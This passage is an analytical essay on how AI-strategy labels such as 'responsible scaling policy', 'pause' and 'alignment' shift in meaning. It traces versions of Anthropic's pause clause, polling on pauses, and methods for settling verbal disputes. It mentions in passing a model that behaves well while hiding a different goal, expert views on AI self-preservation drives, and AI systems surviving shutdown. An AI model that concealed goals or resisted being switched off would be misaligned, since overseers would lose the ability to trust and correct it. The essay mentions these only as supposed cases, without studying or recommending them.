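Critics thought the name "responsible scaling" presumed that companies could scale responsibly. People who wanted a total stop denied this, and they could hardly discuss the policy by name without seeming to concede the point. "Pauses done right" had the opposite bias, since it suggested that the policy would mainly stop companies from scaling. Both names described the same rule, under which a company could continue if its safeguards were ready and had to stop if they weren't.

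"RSP" was also a general term. AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)* quotes a definition from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that advised Anthropic on version 1.0 when it was called ARC Evals. By this definition, a developer uses an RSP to specify what level of capability it can handle safely, and when continuing would be too dangerous until its protections improve. The British government preferred the term "Responsible Capability Scaling". Anthropic welcomed the government's support in a statement titled *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and described its promise to pause as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy.

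Other companies gave similar documents different names, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report that 11 companies besides Anthropic had such documents by early 2026. A search for "responsible scaling policy" could miss most of them.

### The pause clause in four versions

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024. The 2024 policy opens with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The detailed rules are easiest to compare in versions 2.2 (2025), 3.0 (2026) and 3.4 (2026). Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect that July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

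| Version | Operative words | What triggers a delay | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | A model nears a level for which safeguards aren't ready | Not stated for an ordinary pause |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | A model in training matches one that needs this security, and the security isn't ready | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy |
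| 3.0, February 2026 | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and either a clear lead or only careful competitors, and its own safety case falls short | The same two people, with approval from the board and an outside trust if the case for going ahead rests heavily on rivals' risks |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, plus "strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in 3.0, with a new definition of "highly capable" | As in 3.0 |

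Suppose Anthropic's next model reaches a dangerous level before its safeguards are ready, while an equally advanced rival carries on without any. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to pause, and it envisaged loosening the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Under version 2.2, it still had to pause, but a footnote allowed it to lower the required safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. Under version 3.0, introduced two and a half years after the first, Anthropic has no commitment to delay in this situation, because the commitment applies only when it leads or when all its competitors are careful.

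The sentence in version 3.4 about considering a pause first appeared in version 3.1, from April 2026. Anthropic called it a clarification, since the company had always been free to pause. The sentence leaves the decision whether to pause entirely to Anthropic.

Anthropic also kept the clause's operative words but changed definitions on which they depend. In version 3.0, a "highly capable" model was one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. By version 3.4, a model qualified if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress doubled for reasons that probably included the automation of research. If AI tools doubled what researchers achieve but a chip shortage halved it again, progress would continue at its old pace and the second test wouldn't be met. Anthropic explains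 that the threshold is meant to detect a runaway acceleration, and in this case the trend might simply continue.

The meaning of "catastrophic risk" changed too. The examples in version 1.0 started at thousands of deaths, while those in version 3.0 are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed 5,000 people would clearly count under the first description but might not under the second.

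### Why Anthropic rewrote it

Anthropic (2026) explained that parts of its original plan had failed. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended.

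Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had judged that the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's central argument was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help a well-funded team create a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses. Its recommendation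 for the industry is much more demanding and includes security good enough to stop even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet that recommendation alone.

The revised policy added two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that are public but not binding, and Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

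### A broken promise or a revised plan

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on, though he thanked it for admitting this in advance. His main evidence is what employees had said about the policy. When someone complained that it wasn't clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions "are very clear" and quoted the clause. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

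Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz promised that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, he would say publicly that he had been wrong. It's debatable whether the six-week training delay of November 2026 is long enough to count.

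Hubinger later defended his comments, saying he had called the lines clear but had not claimed they would never move. Robert Long, another participant, thought this disagreement was about the word "commitment". It can mean a rule that a company follows until it changes it, or a promise not to change it. Version 1.0 supports the first reading, because it included a procedure for revision with the board's approval. But Anthropic had also written that it expected most revisions to be incremental, and had mentioned a substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency, so a reader in 2023 had good reason to expect the pause clause to last. People who agreed on what "commitment" meant could still disagree about what Anthropic owed to those who had relied on the clause.

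Williams and Freund, giving their own views in a piece for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the loss of the pause commitment but came to view the change more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If it had kept the clause and used the exception for cases where rivals were careless, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred that Anthropic drop the commitment openly, and pointed out that it had not weakened any safeguards already in place. However, they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and that Anthropic would largely be assessing its own work.

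They also argue that the footnote had made all the old commitments conditional in principle. They are right about version 2.2, but they understate the change. As Mowshowitz points out, the footnote applied when another developer was first to cross a threshold, or was about to, and Anthropic would add only a little to the risk. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may cross a threshold first. However, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, so Williams and Freund oversimplify when they say in their summary that it "dropped its pause commitment".

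### What the change logs record

Version 3.0 changed Anthropic's position, and the company said so. In the new introduction, it states that the old policy applied regardless of what rivals did and that the new one doesn't. But the label "the RSP" also changed meaning, from a general promise to pause in 2025 to a much narrower one in 2026. It is doubtful how far version 3.0 still meets METR's definition of an RSP, since most of its conditions for stopping are now recommendations to the industry.

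Anthropic logs changes at the end of the policy and posts dated notes on its website. These are far better records than most strategy labels have. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to provide the sixfold margin. The new version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed margin.

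The logs are less reliable as summaries. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic disclosed this in the policy's log, but its website note describes "minor updates" and mentions only the new commitment that replaced the promise. The two-sentence log entry for version 3.0 describes the new text as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an announcement that never uses the word "pause". Readers would have to read both versions to find out what happened to the pause clause.

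The newer documents also record changes to Anthropic's policy and goals. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has met or substantially altered. One such goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that matched all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. The company met it in October, almost three months early.

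### Old versions in circulation

People mix up the versions. One online bibliography dates Anthropic (2023) to 19 September 2023, but the abstract it gives uses terms that Anthropic introduced in October 2024, such as "Capability Thresholds". AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the October 2024 text under a title with no version number. A reader who took it for the current policy would expect Anthropic to plan for future models using fixed safety levels, which it no longer does.

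Neither entry shows anyone using an old commitment in a new argument. No documented case has turned up in which someone claimed after February 2026 that the original pause clause still bound Anthropic. The nearest example is Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site. It relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP, and describes the policy as a framework to stop AI from developing so fast that it creates catastrophic risks. That description fits the 2023 text better than the current one, but the article doesn't cite the old clause. Eleven days later, Eadicicco (2026) reported a halt to general releases in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Someone who remembered only version 1.0 could easily mistake this halt for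 an application of the old clause.

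## When changed meanings make people argue past each other

Two people can argue about "the RSP" when one remembers Anthropic's 2023 policy and the other has read only the 2026 version. The mix-up is harmless if they are discussing whether Anthropic publishes safety rules, because the company has done so throughout. But they will probably argue past each other about whether the company must stop when its safeguards aren't ready.

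A difference in meaning does harm when the parties fill in a component differently, neither of them says so, and their verdict depends on that component. Suppose two senators disagree about "a pause", and the first means six months while the second means ten years. If the second senator would reject any pause that China didn't join, she would reject six months too, so the hidden difference doesn't affect their disagreement. But if she thinks ten years would be ruinous and six months sensible, they both support a six-month pause and are arguing only because neither has said how long the pause would last.

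Drift in the meaning of "pause" makes people less likely to say how long a pause they mean. People who learned the word from the open letter of March 2023 have no obvious reason to add that they mean six months, nor do people who learned it from MIRI's plans have one to add that they mean a halt lasting decades.

### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of a term. His opening example, from William James, is a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. People who argue about this agree on where the man and the squirrel were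 at every moment.

Asking for definitions often fails, because people can use a word well without being able to define it. Chalmers therefore recommends the "method of elimination", in which the parties ban the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. The sentence must be part of the original dispute, meaning roughly that settling it would lead reasonable people to settle the original claim too. If they find one, at least some of the dispute was real, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they can't, the dispute was probably about the word. If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, they ban that word too and try again.

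Suppose a minister says that the country needs a pause, and her adviser says that a pause would be a disaster. They then try to restate their views without the word "pause". The minister says that companies should not train larger models until inspectors are ready, in about a year. The adviser might reply that he has no objection and had been thinking of a permanent ban, which would end the dispute. Or he might reply that a year is long enough for China to take the lead. Then they disagree about China, and defining "pause" will not settle that. The dispute could also be partly verbal, if he had misunderstood her but still objects to a one-year pause.

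Chalmers stresses that the result depends on who is arguing, because the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real dispute between another. The test can therefore show that a particular exchange about a pause was verbal, but not that the pause debate as a whole is.

When people argue about what something is, he suggests replacing the disputed word with two numbered ones. For example, "safety-1" could mean protection from AI catastrophes, and "safety-2" protection from every harm that AI causes. Two officials who argue about what AI safety is may then find that they agree on everything they can say with the new words, including which work is urgent. Or they may find that one wants to spend most of the budget on safety-1 and the other doesn't.

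The method fails when people have no other words for their disagreement. If a language's only moral word were "good", its speakers might still disagree about morality, but they could not state the disagreement without using that word. Chalmers thinks English has few words this basic. "Pause" clearly isn't one of them. However, arguments about AI strategy sometimes end in claims about what people ought to risk, and "ought" may be one.

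### When the word is worth fighting over

Chalmers calls some disputes verbal but not *merely* verbal, because their outcomes have serious consequences. His examples are disputes over the meaning of "murder" in a trial, the wording of contracts, and words like "torture", which change how a community sees an act.

The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell have studied a related kind of dispute, which they call a metalinguistic negotiation. Plunkett, Sterken and Sundell explain in *Generics and Metalinguistic Negotiation* that the speakers disagree about what a word should mean in their situation, but argue about it implicitly, by using the word in competing ways. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell 2013) opens with R. M. Hare's story of a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. He and the cannibals both use "good" as a general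 term of praise, but they apply it to different people and actions. They seem to disagree, and philosophers have often inferred that they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference, arguing that people can mean different things by a word and still disagree about which standard it should stand for.

The quarrel over whether bias belongs to "AI safety" looks like a negotiation of this kind. Each side mostly knows how the other uses the term, but they keep arguing because money, staff and legal powers may go to whatever counts as safety. Telling them that they mean different things wouldn't help. By contrast, neither of the two senators cares which policy is called a "pause", so they could stop arguing as soon as they noticed the mix-up.

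Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two people who use the word "safety" identically might still disagree about which risks are acceptable. Two agencies might also argue over the word only because each wants it on its letterhead. Her objection means that we can't tell from an argument over a label what else the parties disagree about, though the argument may still have a point.

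### One hundred people and two pauses

Suppose a pollster asks 100 people whether they support "a pause", and 60 say yes and 40 say no. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Some of the 100 take "a pause" to mean a release halt, in which the large companies agree to hold back new models for 90 days if a safety test goes badly. The others take it to mean a training treaty, in which states ban training above a set amount of computing power until they vote to end the ban. The pollster then describes both proposals in full and asks everyone about each.

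| Answer on "a pause" | Proposal in mind | People | Back the release halt | Back the training treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Release halt | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Yes | Training treaty | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| No | Release halt | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| No | Training treaty | 30 | 22 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 76 | 33 |

The release halt has 76% support and the treaty has 33%, so the headline figure of 60% describes neither.

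Of the 45 people who said yes with the release halt in mind, 35 reject the treaty. Of the 30 who said no with the treaty in mind, 22 accept the release halt. These 57 people all accept the release halt and reject the treaty, so counting 35 of them as supporters of a pause and 22 as opponents would create a false disagreement.

Some of the people who said yes also only appear to agree. Six of them want the treaty and reject the release halt, while 35 want the release halt and reject the treaty. These two groups gave the same answer but disagree about both proposals, and they might not find out until somebody drafted a bill. There is also real disagreement between the ten of the 100 people who reject both proposals and the 19 who accept both.

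Drift in the meaning of "pause" could make these people appear to change their minds. If newspapers used the word only for the release halt, 76% would support a pause. If newspapers later used it only for the treaty, support would fall to 33%, and commentators would try to explain a collapse in public support that had not happened.

### Whether people notice

Marti and colleagues found experimental evidence that people understand common words differently without realising it. They grouped participants with similar patterns of answers and treated each group as having its own version of a concept. With about 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. Two random people had a 14% to 70% chance of sharing a version for the animals, and a 13% to 33% chance for the politicians.

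In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a finch is smart. Marti and colleagues again found at least six versions of every concept. Most people agreed that seals are slippery but were divided on whether seals are graceful.

These results, together with the participants' false expectation of agreement, fit two of the conditions for harm, that people give a word different meanings and that they don't say so. But the experiments don't clearly separate differences in meaning from differences in opinion. People who disagree about whether Donald Trump is interesting may be thinking of the same person and mean the same thing by "interesting". The participants also answered alone, so the experiments can't show how often people in a conversation would ask what a puzzling remark meant.

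### Polls on pausing, slowing and banning AI

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". It told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". 69% supported the pause, 13% opposed it and 18% weren't sure. YouGov specified how long the pause would last, but respondents had to guess which kinds of development would stop and who would enforce the pause.

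Later that month, YouGov tested whether the introduction had influenced people. It gave one group no arguments, a second group the supporters' case, and a third group both sides. Support was 58%, 61% and 60%, and YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. This is good evidence that the arguments made little difference. But YouGov asked all three groups about the same six-month pause, so the experiment didn't test whether people would feel differently about a ten-year pause or one that required a treaty.

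Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked about pausing the development of "large-scale AI systems" and found 51% support. It warned that questions on such a new and complicated subject might draw out "pseudo-opinions", answers that don't reflect any settled attitude. The wording could explain the lower figure, but polls also differ when their questions are nearly the same. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February 2026, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71% for May. In September, Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast, while Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults that found 64%. Samples, dates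 and answer options can evidently change a result by more than the gap between YouGov's and Rethink Priorities' figures.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute made a cleaner comparison by asking two versions of one question about the speed of AI development. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 72% preferred slowing down in both versions, but the share who preferred speeding up was 8% in the shorter version and 15% in the more detailed one.

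GovAI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* reports that in 2018, 83% of Americans agreed that AI requires "careful management", and that replacing "AI" with "robots" made no significant difference. By 2023, agreement had risen to 91%. But people who want a few more tests and people who want an international ban can both endorse careful management, so this consensus probably includes a lot of false agreement.

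The public seems to distinguish some policies. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), an overview of some 28 surveys, found that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. It is harder to tell how they separate a pause from a slowdown. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reports a 2025 poll in which 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI and 64% wanted an "immediate pause" until it was proven safe. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% supported both, because 73 and 64 add up to 137. They may want a pause first and slow development afterwards, or may prefer either policy to the present race. Some may also see a pause as a kind of slowdown.

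Two news reports in September 2026 seemed to conflict. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill that combined an AI pause with a ban on superintelligence. Eight days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A voter could consistently hold both views by wanting to ban superintelligence and let other AI continue more slowly. The 68% is also hard to interpret because some voters may have liked only one of the bill's two measures. In a poll the next month, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

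Even when researchers ask about policies separately, they can lose information by combining the answers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI down and support for banning advanced AI on separate scales. The ban scale averages a person's agreement, from 1 to 7, with bans on AI smarter than humans, on very large data centres and on sentient AI. Someone who answers 7, 7 and 1 gets the same score as someone who answers 5 to all three, although the first person strongly supports two of the bans and rejects the third.

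A survey that leaves a word undefined cannot easily detect a change in that word's meaning. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports on a project that repeats the same questions over several years. The researchers defined some terms, such as "sentience", and left others open. They accepted that people would interpret terms differently, and called this "a part of the public opinion we hope to measure over time". That is a reasonable aim, but if answers to a question about an undefined term change, the cause could be new opinions, a new meaning, or both.

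### What AI experts know of the vocabulary

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, shows that even specialists vary in how well they know the field's vocabulary. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of "instrumental convergence", but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The corresponding figures were 47% and 33% for "the AI alignment problem", and 23% and 58% for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people.

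Experts who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But knowing "instrumental convergence" correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry might also lead people to learn the terms.

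Not knowing a term is also different from giving it another meaning. Most of the experts were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. Many of them must have accepted something close to the idea without knowing its name.

The written comments are more direct evidence of people talking past each other. One expert thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. Another thought the mistake was expecting catastrophe from a rogue AI rather than from slow harms to society, such as growing inequality. They evidently understood "catastrophic risk" differently. Field published a selection of the comments, though, so they don't show how common such differences are.

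Field also had participants read one of four short articles, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and found no clear change in their opinions. The survey had a response rate of about 10%, and most of the safety researchers surveyed came from one fellowship programme, so its percentages may not be representative.

### Disagreement that survived long discussion

The best evidence against blaming vocabulary is a disagreement that persisted after people had ample time to explain themselves. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger of AI (*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, March 2024). The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. They spent many hours on each other's arguments, but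 neither group moved far towards the other.

Both groups were forecasting the same stated outcome, so they probably did not disagree only because they had different catastrophes in mind. Their dispute nearly passed Chalmers's test for a real one. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. The worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Saying that the two groups "disagree about AI risk" is therefore true, but misleading without specifying the harm and the time frame.

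The exercise can't show how much confusion labels like "pause" cause, because the participants were forecasting risks, not choosing policies. The institute had also picked them because they disagreed, and there was no comparison group that argued without agreed definitions. Even careful questions can be ambiguous. One reader of the full report could not tell whether a question about AI systems surviving being switched off referred to systems restarting copies of themselves or doing something much harder, such as breaking into secured computing clusters.

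Later publications add little on this point. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal version of the same exercise, not a second test. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up to the institute's earlier forecasting tournament found that both experts and generalist forecasters had badly underestimated near-term AI progress, an error that clearer terms would not have corrected. The generalists had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that then occurred.

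### Four kinds of harm

False agreement is the best documented harm. The clearest cases are the Brundtland definition of sustainable development and the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. None of the letter's signatories who joined the later debate defended the six-month pause. False agreement isn't always harmful, since governments can make a vague treaty more specific later, as they did with the climate treaty. It does the most damage when people treat it as support for a specific measure.

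The evidence for false disagreement is weaker and consists mostly of testimony from Manheim and a few of his readers about the 2023 debate. Nobody has counted such cases. Manheim also said that most of the differences came from predictions, which fits the forecasting exercise. False disagreement probably explains some bad exchanges about AI strategy but not the main division.

A critic who looks only at the word "pause" might unfairly accuse someone of changing sides for supporting a six-month pause in 2023 and opposing a permanent treaty in 2026. Clear cases of this error are hard to find in the AI debate. The closest is the argument over whether Anthropic broke a "commitment", but the critics there had good reasons for their reading. The opposite error, missing a real change of position because the label stayed the same, is easier to document, as with the European Chemical Industry Council's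 support for the precautionary principle.

The reuse of old objections against new proposals has the least direct evidence. The objection that six months is too short to change anything doesn't apply to a treaty without an end date. The warning that China would catch up is strong against a pause by one country, but much weaker against a treaty that China signs and inspectors can verify. Other objections still apply, such as the fear that capabilities would jump suddenly when a halt ends, whether it lasted six months or six years. The precautionary principle is a clearer precedent, since critics often attacked its strongest version when many laws contained a weaker one.

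Support for an old proposal can also be cited in arguments for a newer, different one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that states may come to see a moratorium on superintelligence as being in their own interest. Among its signs of growing concern, it cites the roughly 60% of people who supported the six-month pause proposed in 2023. This is a mild case, because the paper doesn't claim that those people would vote for a moratorium. But a single poll can't show that concern is growing, and someone who wanted companies to stop for six months in 2023 might reject a halt that could last for decades.

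## Practices that limit the confusion

The easiest way to limit confusion over a strategy label is to add a word or two. For example, a writer who cites polls on the 2023 pause can avoid overstating support for a longer halt by keeping the words "six-month". Several other practices take more work. Researchers have tested one of them, printing a definition beside the word, in large experiments on climate and intelligence reports. The evidence for the others is mostly individual cases.

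### Adding a qualifier

Christiano's "intent alignment" is the clearest example of repairing a label with a qualifier. He and Wei Dai tried several pairs of names when they argued about what "AI alignment" meant. Dai asked about keeping "AI alignment" for the broad problem of making AI turn out well and using "AI motivation" for the narrow one. Christiano replied that a word should keep the meaning most people already give it, and proposed "beneficial AI" for the broad problem. Dai was willing to switch if everyone did so together, which never happened. Dai also suggested that Christiano use more adjectives.

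In a 2019 talk, *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano presented intent alignment as one part of "making AI go well". Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, adopted the term in *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review*, where he wrote that agents should be "robustly intent aligned". Other writers later paired it with "outcome alignment", for AI that brings about good results.

Specialists kept using the qualifier "intent", but the meaning of "alignment" on its own remained unsettled. When AXRP's host asked in 2021 what alignment was, Christiano first defined "alignment" and then offered "intent alignment" as the more specific term. The 2022 InstructGPT paper, which he co-wrote, still used "aligned" without the qualifier.

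"Intent" also doesn't specify whose intent matters. Suppose a company tells its chatbot to keep customers talking, and a customer asks for short answers. A chatbot that tries to prolong the conversation is intent-aligned with the company but not with the customer. Under Krueger's definition, the same qualifier describes an AI that behaves as intended, whatever it is trying to do.

### Writing out the six components

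A qualifier usually fixes one component of a proposal, while a full statement fixes all six. "We need a pause on advanced AI until it is safe" has a rough aim and an end point that nobody can check. Here is one way to complete it:

> Once the United States and China have both ratified this agreement, no company in a member state may begin a training run that uses more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The ban lasts 18 months, and only a two-thirds vote of the member states can extend it. Inspectors from each state will check the records of large data centres, and a company that breaks the ban will lose 10% of its annual revenue. The purpose is to give researchers time to develop tests that show whether a model is hiding dangerous abilities.

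Readers can then find out what they disagree about. Someone who feared that China would race ahead might drop the objection, or might doubt that Chinese inspectors would report a Chinese company. Someone who wanted a halt lasting decades will see that this proposal doesn't offer one. An engineer can point out that companies could keep improving their models in smaller training runs. This serves much the same purpose as Chalmers's ban on the disputed word, but before the argument starts. It can also embarrass whoever came up with the slogan, who may never have decided who would do the inspecting.

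Larsen and Dean's plan describes pacing in enough detail to give critics specific claims to dispute, which the word alone does not. Each company would keep a database of all its computing, measured in hours of work by AI chips, with details of each job. In their illustration, a company spends 66% of its computing on capabilities research without pacing and 20% with it. One supplement explains which activities count as capabilities research, and others deal with loopholes and auditing. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

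The evidence that this practice prevents misunderstanding is anecdotal. One reader stopped being confused after Manheim explained what his pause would cover, and dated targets made it possible to check governments' promises on biodiversity. The practice fails when the words used to fill in the components are unclear, such as "capabilities research" or the "large" in "large data centres".

### Shared definitions

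Writers can borrow definitions from a shared document instead of defining every term themselves. One such document is *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which came out of an April 2025 meeting in Singapore where more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed priorities for technical research on AI safety. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University. Its glossary defines alignment as "Creating/modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

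The glossary usefully separates alignment from "control", which means monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary, and from "assurance", which means determining whether a system performs as intended. Krueger complained that people conflate alignment and assurance. But the definition of alignment doesn't specify whose intentions count, so the loan software that refuses applicants from poor districts on its bank's orders could still count as aligned. A model that behaves well while hiding a different goal would meet one part of the definition and fail another.

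The contributors stated that their definitions apply only within the document and made "no claims whatsoever" that they were better than others. This probably made agreement easier, but readers cannot assume that other papers use the same definitions. The contributors took the scope of "AI systems" from the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 33 governments. In both documents the term refers to general-purpose systems, so a program that only plays chess is excluded. Borrowing the scope of a term in this way makes documents easier to compare.

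*AI Security Priorities* lists "harmonized terminology" among the field's needs, but not among its ten most important areas, where a national deterrence strategy ranks first. A shared text can also leave the hardest point open. The European Commission's Communication of 2000 did not settle how much evidence is needed to justify a precaution.

Legal definitions matter more because companies' duties depend on them. California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, in September 2025. According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, the law defines a "frontier model" as one that is general in its output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained on broad data using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other modifications.

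According to the National Law Review, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the most demanding duties, but every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A lawyer can determine whether a model qualifies from the company's computing records, without having to judge which models are the best in the world.

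### When a fixed threshold ages

In ordinary use, a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, so the models that qualify change every few months, while the compute threshold in SB 53 stays the same. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, and that better algorithms halve the requirement every year. After three years it would take 0.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and a company could train an equally dangerous model without reaching the threshold. The legal meaning of "frontier model" would then have diverged from the ordinary one, even though the law had not changed.

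backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed to Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. A commenter noted that the strongest models could still have used more. If even one did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer, but it doesn't need a transparency report for a new model below that threshold, however capable the model is. backslashN worried more about international agreements, many of which would rely on monitoring large concentrations of computing power.

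The open letter's GPT-4 threshold has aged in the opposite direction, since it now covers far more models than it did in 2023.

California's legislators expected their definition to need revision. They wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed this power, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology must send them recommendations every year. This keeps the decision with elected representatives, but any change now requires a new law.

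Another measure would have its own gaps. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. A better algorithm would lower a model's loss without any increase in computing power, so this measure would catch progress that California's threshold misses. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems, whereas California counts the computing used there. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

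### Printing the definition beside the word

The best experiments on how people read defined words come from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, officially defines seven phrases about probability and includes a table of the definitions in its reports. For example, "likely" means a probability above 66%, "very likely" above 90%, and "very unlikely" below 10%.

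Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences, most taken directly from an IPCC report. The volunteers estimated the probability that the report's writers meant each phrase to convey. Some saw only the phrases, some could also open the official table of their meanings at any time, and others saw a range of numbers beside each phrase.

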